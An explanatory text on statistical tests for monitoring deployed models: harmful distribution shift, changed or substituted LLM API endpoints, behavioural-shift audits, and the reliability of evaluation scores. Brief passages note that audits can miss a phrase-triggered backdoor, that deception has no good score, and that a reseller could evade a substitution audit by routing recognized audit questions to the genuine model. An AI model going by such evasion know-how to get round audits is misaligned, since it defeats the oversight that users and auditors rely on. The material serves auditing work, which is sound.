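A test that ignores covariate shift can also ignore harmful shift. If the model's error rate is 1% in shops and 5% online, the shift toward online transactions raises the overall error rate from 1.8% to 3%. With the right weights, the test will treat this shift as expected, so a bank that cares about the overall error rate has to monitor it separately.

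### Correcting guessed labels with a few true ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guesses. A second model guesses labels for the unlabelled examples, and the true labels show how far the guesses distort the estimated risk:

estimated risk = (loss against guessed labels on the unlabelled data) + (loss against true labels − loss against guessed labels, both on the labelled data)

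Suppose the deployed model's error rate appears to be 12% when the team compares its answers with labels guessed by a second model. On the labelled examples, the error rate is 10% by the guessed labels but 15% by the true ones. The corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 10) = 17%. On average, the correction removes any bias in the guesses, so the test remains valid even if the second model is poor. The team then uses the estimate in the same kind of test that Podkopaev and Ramdas use.

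Good guesses make the estimate less noisy. The method can reduce its reliance on the guesses when they are poor. With the best setting, n true labels and N unlabelled examples at each step, the variance is

(variance from true labels alone) × [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between the loss against true labels and the loss against guessed ones. With one true label for every 15 unlabelled examples and a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls by 46%. The team would need about 85% more true labels to achieve the same reduction without guesses. The alarm does not come correspondingly earlier, partly because the corrected estimates can take a wider range of values, which loosens the confidence bounds.

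Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise and on a language model that had to answer increasingly difficult questions. Each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples. The table shows the approximate step at which each event occurred:

| | Noisy images | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk exceeds the tolerance | 600 | 280 |
| Alarm with true and guessed labels | 760 | 500 |
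| Alarm with true labels only | 800 | 530 |

The guesses shortened the delay by about 20% for the images and 12% for the questions. On the images, a method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Better guesses shortened the delay further. On the questions, the alarm came at step 509 on average when a small language model supplied the guesses, and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. These experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the delays would be longer at the usual 5%.

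The method makes no assumption about the quality of the guesses, but the labelled examples must be a random sample of the current data. Customer reports are not random, because people report the frauds they notice. The bank could investigate randomly chosen payments instead, but this is inefficient for finding rare failures. If it checked 1,000 payments a month, it would have only about a 10% chance of including even one from the new scam.

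## Testing whether a model's outputs have changed

The bank's fraud model stayed the same while the payments changed. A company that uses a language model through an API, an interface between programs, may have the opposite problem, because the provider can change the model while the company's prompts stay the same. The company can send prompts and read the replies, but it cannot inspect the model's weights. An endpoint is an API address that serves a particular model.

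### Behaviour change, prompt shift and capability

Let P(y|x) be the probability that the old system gives output y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) the same probability under the new system. The system's behaviour has changed if P(y|x) and Q(y|x) differ for some prompts. A change in the mix of prompts is not a change in behaviour. If customers start to ask more legal questions, the average reply may get longer even though the model answers each question as it did before. To rule this out, the team sends the same prompts to both systems.

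A deployed system's outputs can change even if the model's weights do not. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other parts of the system that can drift, including the documents it retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports that the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) on three occasions in 2025. The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the other.

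Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it well, and behaviour is what it does on the prompts it gets. If a model begins opening every reply with "Certainly!", its behaviour has changed but it is no less capable. When a model loses a skill, its behaviour changes on some prompts, but a test will miss the change if those prompts are not in the test set.

### Why one answer is not enough

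Language models usually choose each token at random. If the model gives token i a score z_i, called a logit, the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice more varied, and a temperature near zero makes the model almost always pick the token with the highest score.

Suppose a model asked to name a colour answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%. Two answers from this unchanged model will differ 42% of the time. If an update lowers the share of "blue" to 50%, an old answer and a new one will differ 50% of the time, so a single mismatch is very weak evidence of a change. With 100 answers from each version, the expected counts of "blue" are 70 and 50, and comparing them gives z ≈ 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.004.

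Setting the temperature to zero can hide a change in the model's output distribution. If the share of "blue" at normal temperature fell from 70% to 55%, the model would still answer "blue" every time at temperature zero. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) make this objection in *Model Equality Testing* to audits that compare only the most likely tokens, since many users sample from the whole distribution.

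### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues use a two-sample test. The auditor draws prompts at random from a fixed set, collects completions from a trusted reference and from the API, and tests whether the two sets of prompt–completion pairs come from the same distribution. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same API at an earlier date.

The difficulty is the number of possible completions. Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has published, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ sequences of 50 tokens. In a small sample, no two completions may be identical, and a test that counts exact matches has nothing to work with. Gao and colleagues instead use MMD with a kernel that counts partial matches:

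k = number of positions at which two completions have the same token, if they answer the same prompt, and 0 otherwise

If each word is a token, "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank closed in 1972" score 4 because their tokens match at four positions. For each prompt, this MMD adds up the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position. It is quick to compute, but like the separate tests on question and answer lengths, it misses a change that affects only how tokens at different positions depend on each other. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel cannot distinguish all distributions, but of the kernels they tried, it had the most power to detect realistic changes.

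The evaluation used five models and 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. Some altered versions of the models carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), and others stored their weights with fewer bits (quantization), which makes a model cheaper to run. With an average of ten completions per prompt from each source, the test's median power was 77.4% at a significance threshold of 0.05. The test was much weaker against the mildest alteration, a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

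The test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Its power was above 50% after one pass through 1,000 examples, or 42 steps. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a narrow update can detectably change a model's outputs on unrelated prompts.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial Llama endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. To allow for providers using either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, they tested each endpoint against both and flagged it only if it differed from both. They repeated each test ten times at a threshold of 0.01 and required rejection in at least half the repeats. Eleven endpoints failed, whereas fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance if all 31 had matched a reference.

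Auditing the most expensive endpoint cost $0.14, $0.83 and $0.93 for the three sets of prompts, and auditing the cheapest cost less than two cents for all three combined.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's completions varied less than the reference completions. A different sampling setting could cause this even with the right weights. Distance was only moderately related to usefulness, explaining 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a set of coding problems. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

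The test has less power if the provider alters only some of the replies. If a share π of them comes from another model, the squared MMD is π² times what it would be if all of them did. At a 20% share, it is 4% of that value. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test did no better than chance at that level of substitution. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model that ran on different software, even at a reputable provider.

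### Numerical variation belongs in the reference

The same model can compute slightly different token probabilities for the same prompt, even before it randomly chooses a token. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group, which depends on how busy the server is, can affect the order of the additions. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages.

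A sensitive test will detect these differences, so the reference sample has to contain them. Suppose a team collects 50 reference replies at three in the morning, when the servers are nearly idle, and 50 new replies at noon. The server load differs between the samples even though the model has not changed. Shuffling individual replies in a permutation test would then be the same mistake as shuffling individual messages from talkative users, because all the replies in each sample share one server load. Collecting both samples at all hours over several days is safer.

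What counts as ordinary variation depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who needs exact reproducibility may want to know about a new type of processor, while a company with a customer service chatbot probably does not. Gao and colleagues, for example, chose to accept both 32-bit and 16-bit weights.

Another approach removes the randomness from token sampling. *DiFR* (2025) compares the provider's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same random seed. The seed leaves few valid tokens at each step, so errors are easy to spot, and the method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. However, the auditor needs both the seed and a trusted copy of the model.

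### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the chosen token along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These show small changes in the probability of each leading token, even when the chosen token stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

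Their method, log-probability tracking, sends a one-letter prompt, "x", and asks for one token of output. After several repeats in each period, it computes

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

A permutation test gives the p-value. The paper's formula omits the 1 that Phipson and Smyth recommend adding to both the numerator and the denominator, but this does not affect the comparison below, which uses S rather than the p-value.

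The sensitivity comparison used five open models, each altered in 58 ways, including fine-tuning, removing weights and adding random noise to the weights. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a test on an altered model yields a larger statistic than a test on the original. A method that does no better than chance scores 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

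| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods' accuracy overlap, so only their difference in cost is certain. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of one weight in 1,024. Model Equality Testing performed equally well only when half the weights were removed. Its score here is low because many of these alterations were far smaller than those in Gao and colleagues' experiments. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

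Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with published weights, where users might expect the most stability. Nobody could verify the changes. Two providers did not reply, and two others declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly.

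The rule for live monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It required S to exceed 1.0, which means the probabilities of the leading tokens had to change by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. A single step of fine-tuning would probably not meet these conditions, so the count is weak evidence about how often small updates occur. At least one of the suspected changes may also have been trivial. On one endpoint, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a cosmetic change in how the software converts tokens to text.

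### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these endpoints, B3IT, which needs only the first token of each reply. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

The formula for temperature shows why such prompts are sensitive. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a 50% chance at any temperature. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's chance rises only to 50.25%, but at a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%. A prompt for which one token scores well above the rest doesn't help detect a small update at low temperature, because the same token stays on top.

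Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and numerical variation make near-ties behave like ties. The method works as follows:

1. Send many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep five that give more than one answer.
2. Collect 50 reference answers to each of the five.
3. At each later check, collect three new answers to each.
4. Compare the new shares of each answer with the reference shares, and average the differences over the five prompts.

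Averaging over several prompts is important when each has so few answers. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time even if the model hasn't changed. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is only about 0.1%.

On a benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at zero temperature reached 0.61 for about the same cost, and 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

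In a separate search on 131 commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of them. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

### Detecting a substituted model

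Buyers who suspect that a reseller has swapped one model for another can use a simpler test. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the shares of each answer help identify the model. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question.

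A chi-squared test for each question gives five p-values, which the method combines into one statistic:

C = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p)) over the five questions

A p-value of 0.5 contributes zero to C, and a tiny one contributes a very large number. If four p-values are 0.5 and the fifth is 0.001, C is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005. The test can therefore detect a substitution even if only one of the five questions is informative. The approximation tolerates some dependence between the questions, which can arise when they go to the same servers.

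Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit of 250 requests gave the right decision more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Substitutions within a model family, such as one Claude model for another, were also detectable.

A rejection doesn't prove that the reseller cheated. The test sometimes rejected the right model when its settings differed, for example when the reseller had added a hidden system prompt. A dishonest reseller could pass the test by recognizing the audit questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

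Another audit, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), requires a local copy of the genuine model, so it works only for models with published weights. *AgentProv* (2026) measures which tools a model chooses when several are available. This is more relevant to a company whose software acts on those choices than a tendency to pick certain colours.

### Testing one scored behaviour

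All these tests look for any difference in the outputs they measure. A team that keeps fine-tuning its own model expects differences and may want an alarm only if a particular behaviour, such as toxicity, changes by more than a set amount. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a sequential test for this purpose. It is an e-process, so the team can check it after every prompt:

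1. Send a new prompt to both the old model and the new one.
2. Score each reply between 0 and 1 with a fixed scoring program. Call the scores b and b′.
3. Multiply the gambler's wealth by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20, for a false alarm rate of 5%. Otherwise, train φ on the new pair and continue.

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier scores how to bet. Its output lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the wealth cannot become negative. The distance between the two distributions of scores is the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any network of this type could produce, and the tolerance, ε, is the largest acceptable distance. If the true distance is at most ε, the expected value of the numerator is at most 1 + ε. This is never more than exp(ε), so the gambler cannot expect to profit.

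A tolerance makes detection slower. With ε = 0.0038, the division reduces the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the wealth grows only if the gains from the bets exceed this reduction.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning them and saved ten checkpoints of each. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of trials, using up to 2,000 prompts. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three original models.

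They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks and set the test's tolerance to the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. The test detected a change in all five versions. The most toxic version, which was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than one that someone had deliberately tuned to refuse less. This suggests that an update's purpose does not always predict its side effects.

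In another experiment, the score measured translation quality, and the tolerance was the change in score from adding examples to the prompt. After 100 prompts, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a specialized multilingual model in nearly all trials. The multilingual model was much better at translation, so the change the test detected was an improvement.

The test detects only changes that alter the distribution of the scores. A model could become worse at arithmetic without affecting its toxicity scores. Opposite changes in its toxicity about two groups of people could also cancel out, because φ receives the scores without the prompts. To detect such changes, the team would have to run a separate test for each group.

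A test can also miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular rare phrase. If none of the test prompts contains the phrase, drawing more samples from those prompts will not help. Richter and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that nobody yet has a good way to score some important behaviours, such as deception.

### The dispute over ChatGPT and prime numbers

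*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 did far worse in June at deciding whether a number is prime, and many readers concluded that it had lost mathematical ability.

Critics objected that the first version of the test had used only prime numbers. On such a test, a model can score well by answering "prime" every time, without checking anything. If an update changes its habitual answer to "composite", its score collapses although it has no less ability than before. The table shows this for an invented model:

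| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "prime" when the number is prime | 98% | 2% |
| Answers "prime" when the number is composite | 98% | 2% |
| Accuracy on primes only | 98% | 2% |
| Accuracy on half primes, half composites | 50% | 50% |

The model's behaviour has changed almost completely, and a two-sample test on its answers would detect this with a handful of questions. But the model could never tell primes from composites, so its skill at this task has not declined. Testing only primes cannot distinguish a change in the default answer from a change in skill.

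A later version of the study included composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. The critics were right about the first test, but a change in the model's default answer cannot explain the whole drop on a test that includes both primes and composites.

The drop doesn't show that the June version had lost the ability. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the June version following instructions to reason step by step less often. If the model can still work out the answer but no longer does so with users' old prompts, its behaviour has changed. To test for lost capability, an auditor would have to try other prompts that get the June version to reason through the problem. GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task between March and June, so one model's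 result does not describe the whole service.

### Anthropic's degraded responses in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that serve the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

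The first bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August, according to a status report quoted by Willison (2025). A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, a week after the fix, Anthropic added to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that this bug had also affected Opus 3. Chauvin and colleagues note in their paper on B3IT that the problems affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

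The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the bugs internally. They at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The three bugs overlapped and had different symptoms, which would also have made each one harder to recognize.

Dilution probably made the faults hard to detect as well. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of the questions in an evaluation, and a bug lowers this to 70% on the requests it affects. The table shows how many questions each sample would need for 80% power at the 0.05 level:

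| Share of requests affected | Fall in the overall pass rate | Questions per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.6 points | About 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | About 2.5 million |

An evaluation on a few hundred questions would probably miss the bug even at its peak. Test requests also have to take the same route as customer requests, because an evaluation run on correctly configured servers would not detect a routing fault.

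Splitting the results by server group would help, just as separate loss curves help in training. If all the affected requests went to one group, its pass rate would be 70% while the others stayed at 80%, and about 290 questions per group would be enough to detect the difference. Characters from the wrong alphabet are even easier to detect because they are normally rare. Suppose 1% of requests are affected and one in a hundred of those replies contains such characters. A service that handles a million requests a day would produce 100 of these replies daily, and their count would rise far above its usual level on the first day.

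## When an evaluation score moves

An evaluation score depends on the model, the test questions, the judge that marks the answers, and chance. The judge may be an answer key, a person or another language model. A fall in the score can come from any of these, and a team can usually find out which by repeating part of the evaluation while holding the rest fixed:

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
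|---|---|
| Sampling error | The same model answers the same questions twice |
| Changed model | Old and new models answer the same questions, with the same judge |
| Changed test set | The old model answers the old and the new questions, with the same judge |
| Changed judge | The old and new judges mark the same stored answers |

The last comparison is cheap but only possible if the team has kept the old answers as well as the scores.

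### A drop of three points

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80%. After an update it answers 385 correctly, or 77%. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.77 × 0.23/500) ≈ 0.026

and z would be 0.03/0.026 ≈ 1.2, for a p-value of about 0.25. But both versions answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question, which reduces the noise just as scoring two checkpoints on the same sequences does.

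In a paired comparison, only the questions whose result changed matter. Call a question a loss if the answer went from right to wrong, and a gain if it went from wrong to right. If the update made no difference, a changed question is equally likely to be either, so

z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains)

The score falls by 15 questions in every row of this table:

| | Losses | Gains | z | p-value |
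|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the two versions unrelated | 92 | 77 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| 65 results changed | 40 | 25 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| 25 results changed | 20 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.003 |

The first row gives the same z as the calculation for independent runs, which in effect assumes that 169 results changed. The same three-point drop can therefore be unremarkable or fairly strong evidence, and the two overall scores are not enough to tell which.

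Pairing also reduces the number of questions a team needs. To detect a three-point drop with 80% power at the 0.05 level, a team would need about 2,900 questions without pairing. With pairing, it would need about 1,100 if 13% of the results change (as in the second row) and 430 if 5% do.

In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests at least 1,000 for any new evaluation. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference. Miller assumes that question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, so the variance should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 730 questions. However, Miller also assumes that the analyst knows the exact probability of a right answer to each question. With one sampled answer per question from each model, the requirement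 rises to about 3,600.

Sampling several answers to each question removes some of this noise. In Miller's example for a single model, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and the team can ignore it if they only want to know whether the model has changed on these particular questions.

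Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove the noise with less compute. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, temperature zero turns every question into a certain success or a certain failure. The variance between questions then triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance with one sampled answer per question at the normal temperature, so temperature zero doesn't reduce the total.

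Many published comparisons omit these calculations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for them, notes that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of 24% to 43%. Running the unchanged model twice, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does, is a simple way to check for this problem.

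### Questions that come in groups

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and the results are correlated, like messages from one user. Miller adjusts for this with a clustered standard error:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − mean)(s_j − mean) over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group

Here n is the number of questions and s_i is the score on question i. The extra term is near zero if scores within a group are unrelated and grows as they become more alike. To compare two models, the analyst applies the same formula to the differences between their scores.

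Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error relative to ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |

The 9,622 questions in DROP carried only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. Grouping hardly mattered on RACE-H, which is also a reading test, so a team has to calculate the adjustment for each test.

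Grouping could overturn the strongest result in the earlier example. If the 20 losses were all the questions on four passages, and the 5 gains were all the questions on a fifth, the evidence would be four passages with losses and one with gains, and z would fall from 3.0 to 1.3.

### Small test sets

These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that specialized benchmarks are often too small for this approximation. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p on n questions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model answers all 20 questions on a benchmark correctly, the square root is zero and the interval has no width, which would mean there is no uncertainty about the model's accuracy.

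The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every true accuracy that would be reasonably compatible with the observed score, and calculates the noise from that true accuracy instead of from the score:

| Correct out of 20 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |

Bowyer and colleagues checked several kinds of interval on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior on accuracy came close to their stated level. For grouped questions, even Miller's clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups did well at every test size.

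Bowyer and colleagues call the result for ungrouped questions a "fairly catastrophic failure", which seems strong for a miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% at 100 questions. They agree that the usual formulas work for tests with thousands of questions. The formulas also carry little risk for a team reporting a single accuracy near 80% on 500 independent questions.

Even on a large test, a paired comparison can have a small-sample problem, because few results may change. With 5 losses and no gains, the formula gives z = 2.2 and a p-value of 0.025. The exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, which is the probability that five fair coin tosses all land the same way. The exact calculation is just as easy, and it is safer whenever only a few dozen results have changed.

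### Noise between checkpoints

A paired test can correctly detect that two checkpoints differ when nothing of interest has happened, because every training step may change some answers. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. If someone changed the data near the end of such a run, a one-point drop at the next checkpoint would be weak evidence that the new data had done harm, even with a tiny p-value.

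The relevant error bar for a change in score comes from the spread of scores across checkpoints or seeds. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders to see whether the spread across checkpoints, which takes less compute to measure, could replace the spread across seeds. The spread over a run's final checkpoints correlated strongly with the spread from initial weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86), so it is a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy. The spreads can still differ in size, so a close decision may need repeated seeds.

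Heineman and colleagues defined a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of scores over the final checkpoints, divided by their mean. They defined its signal as the largest score gap between any two models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the models' mean score. They then measured how often a pair of small models ranked two training datasets in the same order as a pair of larger models did. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this agreement well, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither signal nor noise did so alone.

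The ratio often improved when they replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Accuracy records only whether an answer is right, while bits per byte registers smaller changes in its probability. The table compares the two measures for models with 1 billion parameters, along with how often the ranking by 150-million-parameter models agreed with theirs:

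| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Agreement, usual score | Agreement, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |

The gains are largest where small models solve hardly any problems and their accuracy is therefore mostly noise. However, bits per byte measures something slightly different from accuracy, since a model may assign a higher probability to the reference solution without getting better at producing a correct one. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, which keeps the original measure, also helped, but less. When Heineman and colleagues averaged scores this way for both the small and the large models, agreement on the average of 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

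### The ImageNet replication

A new test set can lower the score of an unchanged model even if its makers copied the original procedure. The best-known case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images from the same source, Flickr, with a similar labelling process. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%.

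They split the drop into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap arises if researchers have tuned their models to the old test images over the years.
- The distribution gap arises if the new images come from a different distribution.
- The generalization gap is the sampling error of the new test set.

With 10,000 images, sampling error was at most about one point at the 95% level, so it could not explain the drop. Tuning was also an unlikely explanation. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so they should have lost more. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the scores followed a line:

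new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Because the slope is above 1, better models lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

They had tried to prevent this by choosing new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. An image's selection frequency is the share of paid workers who agreed that it showed the object named by its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this matching was biased, because about ten workers per image gave only a noisy estimate of each frequency.

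An invented example shows how the bias arises. Suppose 90% of workers would select a clear image and 60% would select an unclear one. In ImageNet, whose makers had already removed poor images, 80% are clear. Among the unfiltered Flickr candidates, only 20% are. Suppose also that eight of ten workers selected one image from each source. By Bayes' rule, the ImageNet image has an 86% chance of being clear and the Flickr image only a 29% chance. The Flickr image is more likely to be an unclear one that, by chance, more workers selected than expected. Matching images by selection rate therefore puts too many unclear images into the new test set, even though the workers' errors are as likely to be high as low.

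Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the original measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. They then estimated how large the drop in accuracy would have been if the true frequencies had matched:

| Method | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Matching on the new measurements | 5.7 points |
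| The same, with a standard correction for bias (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points, ± 1.5 |

In the final estimate, 8.1 of the 11.7 points come from the faulty matching. This estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of true frequencies. The other two corrections give smaller estimates, but all three remove at least half of the drop. Repeating the matching on the original data with five workers per image instead of ten widened the drop from 12 to 14 points, which also supports the explanation.

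The classifiers made more errors on the new images, but Engstrom and colleagues corrected the belief that the two sets were equally difficult. A team that replaces part of its test can avoid the same mistake by running its old model on both versions. If the old model also scores three points lower on the new version, a three-point drop after the replacement is little evidence that the update made the model worse.

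### Test questions in the training data

A test can also lose its meaning when copies of its questions enter the training data, even if the questions themselves stay the same. This usually raises the score, although leaked problems lowered it in the Marin run. Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that uses only the probabilities the model assigns to text.

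It uses the order of the questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the test should find the published order no more probable, on average, than any other. A model that has memorized the published file may find its order more probable. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the published list into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions.
2. For each block, compute the log probability of the questions in their published order.
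3. Shuffle the questions within the block about 50 times and average the log probabilities.
4. Subtract this average from the published order's log probability.
5. Test whether the mean difference over all blocks is above zero.

For example, if the published order scores 0.4 nats higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the test statistic is 0.4 / (1/√50) ≈ 2.8, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.003.

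Oren and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They mixed ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions, into its training data between 1 and 100 times each. The method reliably detected those that appeared at least ten times and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public language models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

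That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the method detects only memorized order. If a training program shuffles the questions individually, or the leaked copy is a paraphrase or a translation, the model can learn the answers without learning the order. A single copy may also have too small an effect to detect.

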